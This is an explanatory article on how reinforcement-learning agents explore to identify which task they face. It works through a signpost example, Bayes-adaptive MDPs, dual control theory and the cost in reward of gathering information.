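# Exploring to Identify the Task: How an Agent Finds Out Which Environment It Faces, and What That Costs in Reward

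## What is exploration to identify the task, and how does it differ from exploration within one task?

Exploration to identify the task is behaviour by which an agent finds out which of several possible environments it is in, so that it can act well there. It is a topic in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program or a robot, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) describes a balance between exploration to identify the task and exploitation, which means earning as much reward as present knowledge allows. The two compete because the actions that would tell the agent where it is may earn no reward, or may lose some.

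A cook on her first day in a stranger's kitchen faces this problem. She knows how to cook and roughly what kitchens contain, but not where this household keeps the salt or which burner runs hot. Opening every cupboard first would make dinner late, but if she starts cooking at once, the sauce may burn while she looks for a spoon. Researchers often use a robot version of this example. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot chef that has to learn its way around each customer's home, and *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes one that must find the ingredients before it can cook with them.

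### Tasks, trials and beliefs

Reinforcement learning usually describes an environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (where the cook stands, what she holds) and a set of actions (open a drawer, light a burner). It also has dynamics, which give the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function, which attaches a number to each action in each state. "Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state depends on the present state and action alone, whatever happened earlier. A task is one complete MDP, so two kitchens with the same floor plan but different things in the cupboards are two tasks. (Usage varies. Liu and colleagues call the whole MDP a "problem" and keep "task" for its rewards.)

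A policy gives, for every state, the action to take or a probability for each action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as cooking one meal. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Many papers multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so that early rewards count for more. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent faces a single task throughout training and aims to find a policy with the highest expected return in that task.

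An agent needs to identify its task only if it could face more than one. A task distribution is the set of tasks the agent may face, together with their probabilities. Beck and colleagues note that, in practice, the tasks in a distribution commonly share their states and actions but differ in their rewards, dynamics or starting states. A trial, which some authors call a "lifetime", is a series of episodes in the same task, over which the agent keeps its memory. For example, a week of dinners in one kitchen is a trial. The next kitchen begins a new trial, in which the cook can't use her memory of the last household's drawers but can still use her knowledge of drawers in general.

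Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the same distinction with a racing game in which the weather changes how slippery the track is. A driver can know from earlier races how to steer, when to brake and which way the road runs, but has to find out quickly how slippery the track is in the current race in order to adjust.

The agent's belief is the probability it gives to each task in the light of what it has seen. It begins as the prior, which is the task distribution itself, and changes by Bayes' rule:

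belief in a task ∝ prior probability of the task × probability, in that task, of the states and rewards that followed the agent's actions

Humplik and colleagues show that this formula depends only on the agent's actions and their results, not on why the agent chose those actions, as long as the agent had no private knowledge of the task. They also rely on the classical result that the current state and the current belief together contain everything about the past that an optimal agent needs. Computing the belief exactly is feasible only in the simplest cases, so most practical agents approximate it. Both the exact computation and the approximation are called task inference.

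Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, trains an agent over many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. It has two nested loops. The inner loop is the adaptation within one trial, as when the cook gets used to one kitchen. The outer loop is the training across trials that shapes this adaptation, as when working in many kitchens teaches the cook to settle quickly into the next. Beck and colleagues note that meta-RL needs much more training data than ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the trained agent may do badly on tasks unlike those it trained on.

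How the finished agent explores depends on which rewards the outer loop counts. Let a trial have N episodes with returns G(1) to G(N), and let the first K be free exploration, meaning their rewards do not count towards the agent's score. The outer loop searches for the agent with the highest average, over the task distribution, of G(K+1) + … + G(N). If K is zero, any reward the agent gives up to explore lowers its score, so it may do better to explore while doing the task. If K is larger, the agent can take risks in the first K episodes that would not be worthwhile if those rewards counted.

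### The signpost example

For example, suppose an agent faces one of two tasks, each with probability one half. It chooses among four actions at each of H steps. It knows every number in the table below but not which task it is in.

| Action | Reward in task 1 | Reward in task 2 | Average reward at the start | Reveals the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −9 | −4 | yes |
| B | −9 | +1 | −4 | yes |
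| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | no |
| S (read the sign) | −2 | −2 | −2 | yes |

Once the agent knows its task, it should take A in task 1 and B in task 2. If it takes either action without knowing the task, its average reward is −4. Taking either one also identifies the task, because each action gives +1 in one task and −9 in the other. S provides the same information at a fixed loss of 2. C is safe but provides no information about the task.

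An agent that considers only the next step's reward takes C, because its average reward of 0.4 is the highest available. C gives 0.4 in both tasks, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief at one half each, and the agent takes C again at every later step. If p is the belief in task 1, the average reward of A is p − 9(1 − p), which exceeds 0.4 only when p is above 0.94, and taking C never changes p. The agent therefore collects 0.4 × H in total, while an agent told the task would collect H. The first agent can't tell from its rewards that anything is wrong. Whether reading the sign is worth the reward given up depends on how many steps remain in which to use the answer.

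Liu and colleagues built a visual version of this situation. Their agent moves through a three-dimensional scene with coloured objects, a barrier and a sign. The sign names a colour (blue, red or green, depending on the task), but the agent cannot read it from where it starts. Collecting the object of the right colour and shape earns +1, collecting the wrong object earns -1, and collecting nothing earns 0. To average more than 0, the agent has to walk round the barrier and read the sign. Staying away from the objects corresponds to action C. The 2023 paper *First-Explore, then Exploit* identifies problems like this, where exploring means giving up early reward, as the kind on which the usual meta-RL methods fail. It proposes training exploration and exploitation separately.

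### Exploring a single unknown task

Most of the literature on exploration concerns exploration within one task. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi et al., 2021) starts with an agent that usually has no prior knowledge of its task and must learn, by acting in a single environment, what its actions do and where the reward is. Following Thrun (1992), the survey divides the methods into undirected ones, which pick exploratory actions at random, and directed ones, which use what the agent has recorded so far to steer it towards parts of the environment it knows less well.

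The simplest undirected method is ε-greedy. On most steps the agent takes the action that looks best, and on a small fraction ε of steps it takes a random action. Designers usually reduce ε during training. Directed methods often add a novelty bonus, an extra reward for going somewhere unfamiliar. Balloch, Kim and colleagues describe several versions in *The Role of Exploration for Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A count-based bonus is larger for states that the agent has visited less often. Random network distillation trains one neural network to predict the output of another, which is fixed at random settings, on the states that the agent visits. A large prediction error means the state is probably new, so the size of the error becomes the bonus. Curiosity methods reward the agent for events that its own model of the environment predicts badly. They have a well-known weakness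 called the "noisy TV" problem. A screen that shows random images never becomes predictable, so the agent may keep watching it.

These are reasonable tools for an agent that knows nothing about its environment, and they have worked on hard problems. They waste steps when the agent already knows what the possible tasks are, and the signpost example shows how.

A learner without the table can't know that a reward of +1 from A implies −9 from B, so it has to try all four actions. Trying each one once gives it a total reward of 1 − 9 + 0.4 − 2 = −9.6 in either task. A learner with the table finds out as much from the sign alone, for a reward of −2.

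Random exploration still does poorly when the first learner has the table. Suppose the learner picks one of the four actions at random with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Three of the four actions reveal the task, so the chance of learning it on any step is 0.075, and the wait is about 13 steps on average. The action that finally reveals the task brings an average reward of −3.3, which is worse than the sign. The random steps continue after the task is known, and each brings −2.4 on average where the right action would have brought 1. At one step in ten, this loses 0.34 per step, more than half of the 0.6 per step gained by knowing the task. Letting ε shrink limits the later loss, but a smaller ε also lengthens the wait.

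A novelty bonus fails in another way. If the agent pulls A and receives +1, it knows that it is in task 1 and that it would lose 9 by pulling B. But B still carries a full bonus because the agent has never pulled it. The bonus depends on how often the agent has done something, which is a poor guide to what it has left to learn. It can also reward the agent for examining unfamiliar details that are irrelevant to the task.

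### Where the two kinds of exploration part

In task-level exploration, an agent acts to find out which task it faces, whereas in within-task exploration it acts to find better behaviour in one fixed task, without knowledge of related tasks.

The two kinds of exploration differ first in how much the agent doesn't know. Within one task, the dynamics and rewards may be anything. Standard exploration methods are designed for that case, and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies* (2018) describes them as "largely task agnostic", meaning that they don't use the structure of the task at hand. When exploring to identify the task, the agent starts with or has learned a prior over tasks, and it may lack as little as one bit of information, as in the signpost example.

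Exploring to identify the task changes which states count as informative. In *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Brunskill and Li (2013) studied an agent that meets a sequence of tasks from a small finite set, such as a tutoring program whose students fall into a few types. They call a state informative if two of the candidate models disagree enough about its rewards or dynamics. An unvisited state is therefore uninformative if all the candidates agree about it, while a familiar state can be the most informative place to go at the start of every new trial. The agent in the signpost example has good reason to read the sign again even if it has read it in a thousand earlier trials.

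That also affects how long exploration lasts. Brunskill and Li prove, under assumptions about how far apart the tasks are and how easily the agent can reach every state, that identifying the right model can take much less experience than learning a task from scratch. Liu and colleagues' agent handles a new task in two episodes, one to explore and one to exploit, whereas learning from scratch can take millions. This rough comparison somewhat favors meta-RL because it omits the long training that came before. The agent learns each new task faster, but that justifies the training only if there are enough new tasks.

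The designer can also turn off within-task exploration once the policy is good. Balloch and colleagues report that work on single tasks treats exploration as a "necessary evil" and assumes that any exploration beyond what exploitation needs is wasted computation. Task-level exploration begins again with every trial, even after training, and the agent could not adapt if it were removed.

Finally, the two kinds of exploration differ in how the agent behaves. An ε-greedy agent mostly follows its current best policy and occasionally acts at random, whereas task-level exploration may look nothing like the behaviour that earns the reward, as when an agent reads a sign before pulling A or opens cupboards before cooking. How different the two behaviours are depends on the task distribution. Liu and colleagues note that in several standard meta-RL tests the tasks differ mainly in their rewards, for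 example in how fast a simulated animal should run. The best way to explore is then to run at different speeds until one earns a high reward. Because an agent can score well on such tests without learning to investigate its environment, they built new ones.

The boundary between the two kinds of exploration is less sharp than these contrasts suggest. If an agent faces one unknown MDP and has a prior over its dynamics and rewards, that prior is already a task distribution, and learning the MDP is the same as identifying the task. Beck and colleagues set out the mathematics this way, and Amin and colleagues group Bayesian methods for a single unknown MDP and meta-learned exploration together as "deliberate exploration". In this view, within-task exploration is task-level exploration with an extremely broad prior or no explicit one.

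Brunskill and Li's algorithm combines the two kinds of exploration. It treats an action in a given state as known if it has tried that action there often enough, which is the single-task criterion, or if all the remaining candidate models agree about it, which is the task-level criterion. When only one model is left, most of the environment often becomes known at once. If the candidates don't help, the algorithm still explores about as well as its single-task counterpart. The candidates come from a first phase in which the agent explores several tasks in the ordinary way. The two kinds of exploration therefore differ in degree, depending on how much the prior rules out.

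### The differences worth finding

An agent rarely needs to identify its task fully, in the sense of learning everything that distinguishes it from the others. Humplik and colleagues note that in many tasks an agent can act optimally without the full belief. Beck and colleagues give the underlying principle that optimal exploration reduces uncertainty only where doing so raises expected future return.

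The gap between the two can be counted in one of Liu and colleagues' test environments, a grid where coloured buses carry the agent to four possible goal locations. Which bus goes where varies from task to task, and with four buses and four destinations there are 24 arrangements. The grid also has grey buses, which lead to places that are never on the best route to any goal. Their destinations vary in 24 ways as well, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 distinct tasks. Only the 24 arrangements of coloured buses affect the best policy, so an agent that rides the grey buses to find out which of the 576 tasks it faces is wasting its time. Similarly, the agent in their kitchen needs to know where the ingredients are but not what colour the wall is.

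One can sort tasks into groups so that a single policy is best for every task in a group, and the agent needs to identify only the group. Suppose the sign in the signpost example could stand on a red or a green post, with no effect on any reward. There would then be four tasks but still only two groups, so seeing the post's color would not help the agent choose a policy, even though it would halve the number of possible tasks. Some training methods remove such irrelevant information before they reward an agent for what it learns.

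Even when a difference between tasks changes the best policy, finding out which task it is may not be worth the lost reward. For example, a cook who has to make only one omelette doesn't need to find out the oven's true temperature.

### Why a well-informed agent is a poor teacher

An agent tends not to learn task-level exploration by copying an expert that has been told its task. Such experts are easy to produce in simulation, but they have nothing to find out. In the signpost example, the expert always pulls A in task 1 and B in task 2, and never touches S. Beck and colleagues give a spatial example, in which the goal lies somewhere on a circle around the starting point. An agent that knows the location "never needs to explore" and walks straight there. Without that knowledge, an agent should spend most of its time walking round the circumference, but a recording of the informed agent contains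 no examples of this.

Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, calculate the harm from naive imitation in a variant of an old puzzle. An agent faces two doors, one hiding gold (reward 10) and the other a tiger (reward −100). It can open a door or listen, which gives a reward of −1 and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows and opens the right door, so over many demonstrations it opens each door about half the time. A naive imitator concludes that the expert chooses at random and does the same, which gives an expected return of −45γ. An agent that listens first gets 10γ − 1. With γ close to 1, these returns are roughly −45 and 9. In the signpost example, copying the expert in this way would give −4 per step, whereas the agent could get 0.4 from C without a teacher.

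*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) explains the mechanism in general terms. The student learns the teacher's behaviour averaged over what the teacher can see and the student cannot, and that average may not be a good policy in any of the tasks. In the paper's example, one of N doors opens only to a code that the agent would have to work out by trial and error. An imitator ignores that door and opens one of the others at random, for an expected return of −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), or about −1.6 with ten doors.

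How much this matters depends on how hard the task is to recognise. If an agent can recognise it after a step or two of ordinary behaviour, informed and uninformed agents act alike almost from the start, and Beck and colleagues note that designers can then let them share much of a policy. Differences in the informed agent's behaviour across tasks also show which facts about the task matter, though never how to obtain them. Vuorio and colleagues make a related point about robots that learn from people. A person who picks fruit judges ripeness partly by touch. A robot with only a camera would benefit from turning a fruit it is unsure about to see the other side, but no recording of the person will contain that movement.

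### Exploring during training

If nobody can demonstrate the right way to explore, the outer loop has to discover it, which requires a second kind of exploration. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a treasure hidden in tall grass, at a different place in each task. The agent can search the grass until it finds the treasure, or it can climb a mountain, see where the treasure is and walk straight to it. Climbing is slow and carries an extra penalty, but on average it leads to a higher return. Both are strategies for task-level exploration. To find out that climbing is better, the training process must try both strategies in many tasks and compare the results. The paper calls this search through possible strategies meta-exploration.

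We judge the two kinds of exploration by different standards. In the inner loop, every penalty on the mountainside counts against the agent in episodes whose rewards count. Meta-exploration happens before anyone uses the agent, and its purpose is to give the outer loop experience to learn from, not to earn reward. In the signpost example, task-level exploration is reading the sign. Meta-exploration is trying the strategies "always take C", "pull A and see" and "read the sign, then act on it" over many training trials, long enough to learn how much reward each one earns.

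Random actions and novelty bonuses, the tools of single-task exploration, are also useful for learning how to identify the task, though the bonuses need to take the agent's belief about the task into account. Zintgraf and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated running animal that has to go either forwards or backwards, with equal probability. It receives informative rewards only once it has moved some distance from the start, so the best plan is to run one way and turn round if that direction proves wrong. They gave the agent the exact belief at every step, so it did not have to learn task inference, but ordinary training still failed to teach it the plan and gave an average return of −3. A bonus for unfamiliar states raised the return to 639, and a bonus for unfamiliar combinations of state and belief raised it to 824. With the first bonus, the agent went out to check one direction,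 but if it was wrong, it came back and stayed near the start. It had visited the other side often enough in other trials for the states there to count as familiar. The second bonus still rewarded it for going there, because being there while knowing that the direction was right was an unfamiliar combination.

Exploration and meta-exploration are also hard to separate in practice. Beck and colleagues observe that the two loops share their data, so a change to one affects the other. A bonus for learning about the task makes the agent investigate more within each trial, which also gives the outer loop more varied experience. If the bonus stayed in place, it would reward the trained agent for investigating even after the answer had stopped being useful. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore reduce their bonuses over the course of training, so that the trained agent climbs the mountain only if the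 treasure is worth more than the reward lost by climbing.

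## When is it worth giving up reward now to find out which task one faces?

An agent should give up reward now to find out its task if the answer will raise its later reward by more than the amount it gives up. In *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, Dearden, Friedman and Andre measure this benefit with the value of information, a concept from decision theory that means the expected improvement in future decisions from having the information. This value depends on what the agent would do without the information and on how often the agent can use it. For example, a cook who has taken a job for a year has good reason to test the oven on her first morning, because she can use what she learns all year.

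### Solving the signpost example

In the signpost example, the right choice between A and B earns 1 and the wrong one loses 9. C always earns 0.4, and S, which reads the sign, loses 2. C is the only action that gives the agent no information about which task it faces.

Knowing the task raises the reward per step from 0.4 to 1, so it is worth 0.6 on every step that remains. Reading the sign costs the 2 points and also the 0.4 that C would have earned on that step, which makes 2.4. Four later steps at 0.6 each pay this back exactly, and from the fifth onwards the agent is ahead. The totals give the same answer:

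- read the sign, then act on it: −2 + (H − 1) × 1 = H − 3
- always take C: 0.4H
- reading is better if H − 3 > 0.4H, so if 0.6H > 3, so if H > 5

At H = 5 both plans earn 2. At H = 10, reading earns 7 and C earns 4, while an agent told its task at the start would earn 10. Reading earns 3 less than that because the agent must first find out its task, and no policy can close this gap.

If the agent is going to read the sign, it should do so on the first step, because each step of delay replaces a later reward of 1 with a reward of 0.4 now, a loss of 0.6.

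The agent could also find out by trying A. If it assigns probability p to task 1, the first step earns 10p − 9 on average, and the other H − 1 steps earn 1 each, because the first result reveals the task. The total is H + 10p − 10, which beats the sign's H − 3 when p is above 0.7. By symmetry, trying B is better than the sign when p is below 0.3. At even odds, trying either one earns H − 5, two points less than the sign. An agent that is fairly sure of its task therefore doesn't need to investigate separately, because it can find out whether it is wrong by taking the action it thinks best.

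The agent also needs to be less sure before it tries A when more steps remain. On the last step, A beats C only if p is above 0.94. With three steps left the threshold is 0.82, because the agent can use the result on the other two. At p = 0.85, a single pull of A averages −0.5, so the agent should decline it on the last step. With three steps left, pulling A and acting on the result earns 1.5 in total, compared with 1.2 for C. The threshold falls by 0.06 for each extra step until it reaches 0.7 at five steps, where the sign becomes the better way to find out which task the agent faces.

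Some problems have no fixed end, and the discount factor γ then takes the place of H:

- read the sign: −2 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = −2 + γ/(1 − γ)
- always take C: 0.4/(1 − γ)
- multiply both by (1 − γ): reading is better if −2 + 3γ > 0.4, so if γ > 0.8

This agrees with the result for a fixed length. If γ is the chance that the trial continues after each step, a trial with γ = 0.8 lasts five steps on average.

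A greedy agent is short-sighted because it compares only the next rewards. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a method by Dearden and his co-authors that tries to correct this without solving the whole problem. Their agent samples possible tasks from its belief and solves each one as though it were the true task, which gives a range of possible values for every action. It then adds to each action's average value the expected gain from learning that action's true value, counting only cases where the discovery would change the agent's choice.

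This method can fail, as it does on the signpost example. With ten steps, and the task treated as known from the second step on, C has an average value of 9.4, S has 7, and A and B have 5 each. A is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. Learning its true value would change the agent's choice only if it is worth 10, which is 0.6 more than C, so A gains half of 0.6, or 0.3. S gains nothing, because its value is 7 in both tasks. The agent therefore takes C, learns nothing, and makes the same calculation on the next step. The method credits each action only with what the agent would learn about that action, but the sign is useful for what it shows about A and B. The survey criticizes one-step measures more generally, because they can give a very limited view of what some actions reveal.

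### Treating the belief as part of the state

The exact solution treats what the agent knows as part of the situation it is in. Zintgraf, Schulze and colleagues (2021), in *VariBAD*, set this out for meta-RL in the form of a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. It is an ordinary MDP with a larger state, which joins the environment's state s to the agent's belief b. Researchers call the pair a hyper-state. Write b(M) for the belief in task M. The parts of the BAMDP are then:

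- Expected reward of action a: the sum over tasks of b(M) × the reward of a in state s in task M.
- Probability of moving to state s′: the sum over tasks of b(M) × the probability of that move in task M.
- New belief b′: the old belief updated by Bayes' rule, as before.
- Objective: the highest expected total reward over H steps.

H here counts every step of the trial, so five episodes of 20 steps make H = 100. The result of the agent's action fully determines its new belief, so the only randomness is in which result occurs.

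Because the BAMDP is an MDP, the standard method for solving MDPs applies to it. Let V(h; s, b) be the most that an agent can expect to earn in h more steps from hyper-state (s, b). With no steps left it is zero. For every other h,

V(h; s, b) = the highest, over actions a, of [expected reward of a + average of V(h − 1; s′, b′) over the possible results]

The calculation works backwards from the last step. The signpost example has a single environment state, so only the belief varies. At a belief of 0 or 1, the agent knows its task and V equals h. At a belief of one half, the results are as follows.

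| Steps left | C now, then the best plan | S now | A or B now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −2 | −4 | C |
| 2 | 0.8 | −1 | −3 | C |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0 | −2 | C |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1 | −1 | C |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2 | 0 | C or S |
| 6 | 2.4 | 3 | 1 | S |
| 10 | 6.4 | 7 | 5 | S |

A policy that takes the best action at every hyper-state is Bayes-optimal. It reads the sign when doing so raises expected total reward, and it needs no curiosity term or information bonus because V at the next step already includes the benefit of reading. With nine steps left, an agent that knows its task can expect 9, and one that is still at even odds can expect 6. Reading the sign therefore gains the agent 3 points, more than the 2.4 it gives up. Adding a bonus would count the same benefit twice. With four steps left, for instance, a bonus of 1 for learning the task would raise the sign's apparent value from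 1 to 2, above C's 1.6, and the agent would lose 0.6 of real reward by reading it.

Zintgraf and colleagues describe the Bayes-optimal agent as reducing its uncertainty "only insofar as doing so helps maximise expected return". They illustrate this with a grid in which the goal lies in an unknown cell of a marked region. The agent treats every unsearched cell in the region as equally likely to hold the goal. It searches those cells in order until it finds the goal, and from the second episode on it does as well as an agent told the goal's position. It never rechecks a cell it has ruled out, because doing so could not change what it does next. In *Optimal trade-off between exploration and exploitation*, the control engineers Simpkins, de Callafon and Todorov likewise observe that minimising a single cost function can in principle produce both exploratory and ordinary actions. They add that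 this is difficult in practice because the controller has to respond to how uncertain its estimates are as well as to the estimates themselves.

### Why the exact solution is out of reach for most problems

The signpost example has only three beliefs worth considering (one half, and certainty either way) because there are two tasks and every informative action immediately reveals which one the agent faces. Most problems are harder. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that knows the rewards but has to learn the probability of every move from one state to another. If any of the n states can follow any other, the agent can reach n^t different hyper-states at step t, and it needs a best action for each. With five states, this is about 9.8 million hyper-states after ten steps and about 95 trillion after twenty.

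Zintgraf and colleagues list three obstacles to solving a BAMDP, and planning is the last. The agent first needs a mathematical description of all the rewards and dynamics it might meet, which designers seldom have. It also needs to apply Bayes' rule to that description, which is often infeasible. They call solving the BAMDP "hopelessly intractable" for most interesting problems, and their method, VariBAD, trains a neural network to approximate the solution.

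One family of problems has an exact and manageable solution. In a multi-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, each with an unknown distribution of rewards. John Gittins proved in 1979 that if the arms are independent and later rewards are discounted, the agent can act optimally by computing a number for each arm from that arm alone and always pulling the arm with the highest number. This number, now called the Gittins index, is the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that the agent can achieve by pulling that arm and choosing when to stop. If the agent knows little about an arm, the arm's index is higher than its average reward, because the agent can keep pulling the arm if it does well and drop it if it doesn't. The index therefore includes the value of information, and the agent doesn't have to plan over combinations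 of arms.

The theorem does not cover the signpost example. Its proof requires that pulling one arm leave the agent's knowledge of the others unchanged, but here the agent learns everything about B from the result of A. Considered alone, S always gives a reward of −2, so its index is −2 and an agent choosing by index would never pick it. In task-level exploration, actions often carry information about one another because the task determines the results of all of them. This makes it possible to learn a task quickly, but it also rules out the simplest exact method.

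### Dual control

The theory predates modern reinforcement learning. Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced the idea to engineers who design automatic controllers, and later that year, in *Dual control theory. II*, he derived the general form of the optimal solution. A controller with incomplete information about a system must both bring the system to the desired state and find out how it responds, and these two goals may require different actions. In the abstract of *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), Feldbaum described dual control as combining "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with directive ones. The trial actions correspond to S and the directive ones to A, B and C.

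Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, use perhaps the simplest possible example to show how the two jobs conflict. A controller tries to push a drifting quantity x back to zero. It knows everything except b, the strength and direction of the effect of its push. It has an estimate μ of b, with variance σ². If a is the known rate at which x carries over to the next step and U is the price of pushing, the best push with one step left is

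u = −aμx / (U + σ² + μ²)

The more uncertain the controller is about b, the larger σ² is and the more weakly the controller pushes. This caution is sensible because a strong push in the wrong direction makes things worse. But the controller learns little about b from a weak push, so it stays uncertain and its next push is weak too. If the uncertainty is large enough, the controller almost stops acting. Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, and it closely resembles an agent taking C forever.

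Caution of this kind is optimal on the last step, because the agent will have no later chance to use what it learns. Klenske and Hennig show that probing, or acting partly to gain information, can appear only with at least two steps to go. In their two-step example, expected cost is lowest when the controller pushes in one direction or the other rather than doing nothing. Even this calculation has no closed-form solution, so they estimated the expected cost by random sampling. A paper from November 2026, *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification*, still describes exact dual control as tractable only for relatively small problems.

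Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured how much a controller loses by ignoring the value of information. They used a two-step problem of the same type and averaged each controller's cost over 10,000 simulated runs. In one of their seven cases, the controller's initial estimate of b was zero, so a push was as likely to move the system the wrong way as the right way. Four controllers that did not probe chose a first push of zero and had an average cost of 24.10. The optimal controller pushed with a strength of 1.67, saw which way the system moved and used that information on the second step, which lowered the average cost to 17.60. An approximate dual controller pushed harder than the optimal one, at 2.40, but still lowered the cost to 18.70.

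In the other six cases, caution mattered more than probing. A cautious controller that took no account of future learning came within half a percent of the optimal cost in five of them and within 5% in the sixth. The approximate dual controller did worse than the cautious one in all six. Bar-Shalom and Tse explain this partly by the short horizon and partly by accidental learning, because any reasonable first push in these cases revealed something about b, whether or not it was meant to. Planning to learn is therefore worthwhile mainly when the agent would learn little by acting well in the short run. The signpost example is an extreme case, since the agent learns nothing from C.

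Planning can help more in a longer problem. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, simulated a system with six unknown parameters that had to reach a target after 20 steps. Over 20 runs, a controller that knew the parameters had an average cost of 6, one that treated its current estimates as exact had a cost of 114, and an approximate dual controller had a cost of 14. When the target was made harder to hit, the costs were 15, 104 and 28, in the same order. The dual controller used more energy at the start to learn about the system in this harder version. The controller that treated its estimates as exact also learned more about how the system responded, because reaching the target required stronger control near the end. Its slightly lower cost is only weak evidence that this learning helped, since its costs varied by more than 100 between runs.

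### Free exploration and scored exploration

In all these problems, every step counts towards the score. The trade-off changes if the agent gets K free episodes, whose rewards don't count. Suppose that the first step in the signpost example is free and M scored steps follow. An agent that uses the free step to find out its task earns M, and one that uses it on C earns 0.4M. Finding out is now worthwhile even if only one scored step follows, whereas it needed at least five when the first step counted. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent finds out. Reading the sign, pulling A and pulling B all lead to a score of M, though the sign loses 2 and the other two lose 4 on average and sometimes 9. A designer who sets K above zero is therefore assuming that these losses don't matter.

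That is reasonable if the free episodes run in a simulator or on a test rig where nothing can break. It is a mistake if the losses are real and the designer has merely left them out of the score. The robot chef is a harder case, because a customer may be happy to wait an hour while it explores but not to have it smash a jar to see what is inside. One solution is to give the rewards of the exploratory step a reduced weight w. Reading the sign is then worthwhile if 0.6M exceeds 2.4w, which means M must exceed 4w. At w = 1 this is the original rule, and at w = 0 the agent always explores. But any weight above zero is enough to make it choose the sign over A and B.

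Even when reward during exploration doesn't count, the agent has limited time to explore. In Liu and colleagues' grid of buses, an agent with one such exploration episode can ride only a limited number of buses, so it should still skip the irrelevant grey ones. The value of information still determines what to explore first. With enough exploration time, the value of information stops mattering, and the agent can also learn things that will hardly help it.

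Counting the reward from every step suits problems in which the learning itself affects someone. Zintgraf and colleagues give the examples of healthcare and education, where a patient or student receives the exploratory actions along with the good ones. Hoppmann and Scholz note that the question of whether to give up reward for information hardly arises in branches of machine learning that use a fixed dataset. In meta-RL, the agent's own actions determine which data it gets, so the objective has to include the reward it collects while learning.

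### How the length of the scored period changes the best strategy

The sign pays in a trial of six steps and not in one of four, although the tasks, the rewards and the agent's uncertainty are the same in both. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied this effect of length, which they call the agent's lifetime, in a bandit with two arms. One arm always pays 0. The other has an average reward μ that stays fixed within a lifetime but varies between lifetimes, following a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation σp. Each single reward also varies around μ by chance. An agent with a lifetime of T pulls should try the uncertain arm n times and then settle on whichever arm looks better. The best n makes this total as large as possible:

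−n + average of [(T − n) × μ × probability that the agent's estimate of μ is positive]

The first term is the expected reward lost by exploring, 1 per pull. The second is the reward the agent gets afterwards if it stays with the uncertain arm.

The formula is simplest when single rewards don't vary, so that one pull reveals μ. The agent then gives up an average reward of 1 on that pull and gains the average of max(μ, 0) on each of the other T − 1. If σp is 2, that average is about 0.40, and trying the arm is worthwhile in a lifetime of four pulls. If σp is 1, the average is 0.083 and the lifetime must be at least 14 pulls. If σp is 0.5, an agent with fewer than about 237 pulls should never try the arm, because it is better than the safe one in only about one lifetime in 44, and then only slightly. Chance variation in single rewards makes trying the arm less worthwhile, since the agent has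 to pull it several times to learn much about μ.

Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary between conditions in which the agent should explore and those in which it shouldn't. Exploring only a little is seldom the best choice, because a few noisy pulls give up reward without settling the question. A longer lifetime makes exploring worthwhile under more conditions. They also trained recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on 400 combinations of σp and noise. The networks explored about as much as is optimal under the formula, and where the optimal amount is zero, they took the safe arm.

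An agent can therefore have two reasons not to adapt. The first is that the same behaviour is best in nearly every task, so there is nothing to adapt to. The second is that adapting would help a great deal but would take too long. In the second case, the agent seems to an observer not to have noticed that its tasks differ, but ignoring the differences is the right policy for the time it has.

They also found the effect when the agent had to move around a 6 × 6 grid. The grid contained a small reward in a fixed place, a medium one in one of five possible places and a large one in one of eleven. After reaching any reward, the agent returned to the start and could go again. Agents trained with short lifetimes walked to the small reward over and over. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the large one. When too few steps remained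 to reach the reward they had been collecting, the agents that explored turned to the small one nearby.

The result matters to anyone who trains a robot to adapt quickly. Lange and Sprekeler warn that short training trials favour rules of thumb that explore too little to find the best policy, even though such trials limit wear on the machine and seem the natural way to get fast adaptation. A designer who sees no adaptation after such training should check whether the trials were long enough for adaptation to increase reward before concluding that the method doesn't work.

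### What the theory takes for granted

A Bayes-optimal policy is the best on average for a given prior, set of tasks and trial length. In practice, an agent may be wrong about any of these.

An error in the prior reduces reward only if it changes what the agent does. In a ten-step signpost trial, an agent whose belief in task 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 reads the sign and earns 7, whatever the true odds. An agent that wrongly starts with a belief of 0.8 pulls A and expects to earn 8, but if the tasks are equally common, it earns 5 on average. Reading the sign is a form of insurance here, since it gives up the same amount of reward in both tasks and helps most when the agent's confidence is misplaced. In meta-RL, as Beck and colleagues note, nobody has to write the prior down because the agent needs only samples from it, though those samples may not match the tasks it meets later.

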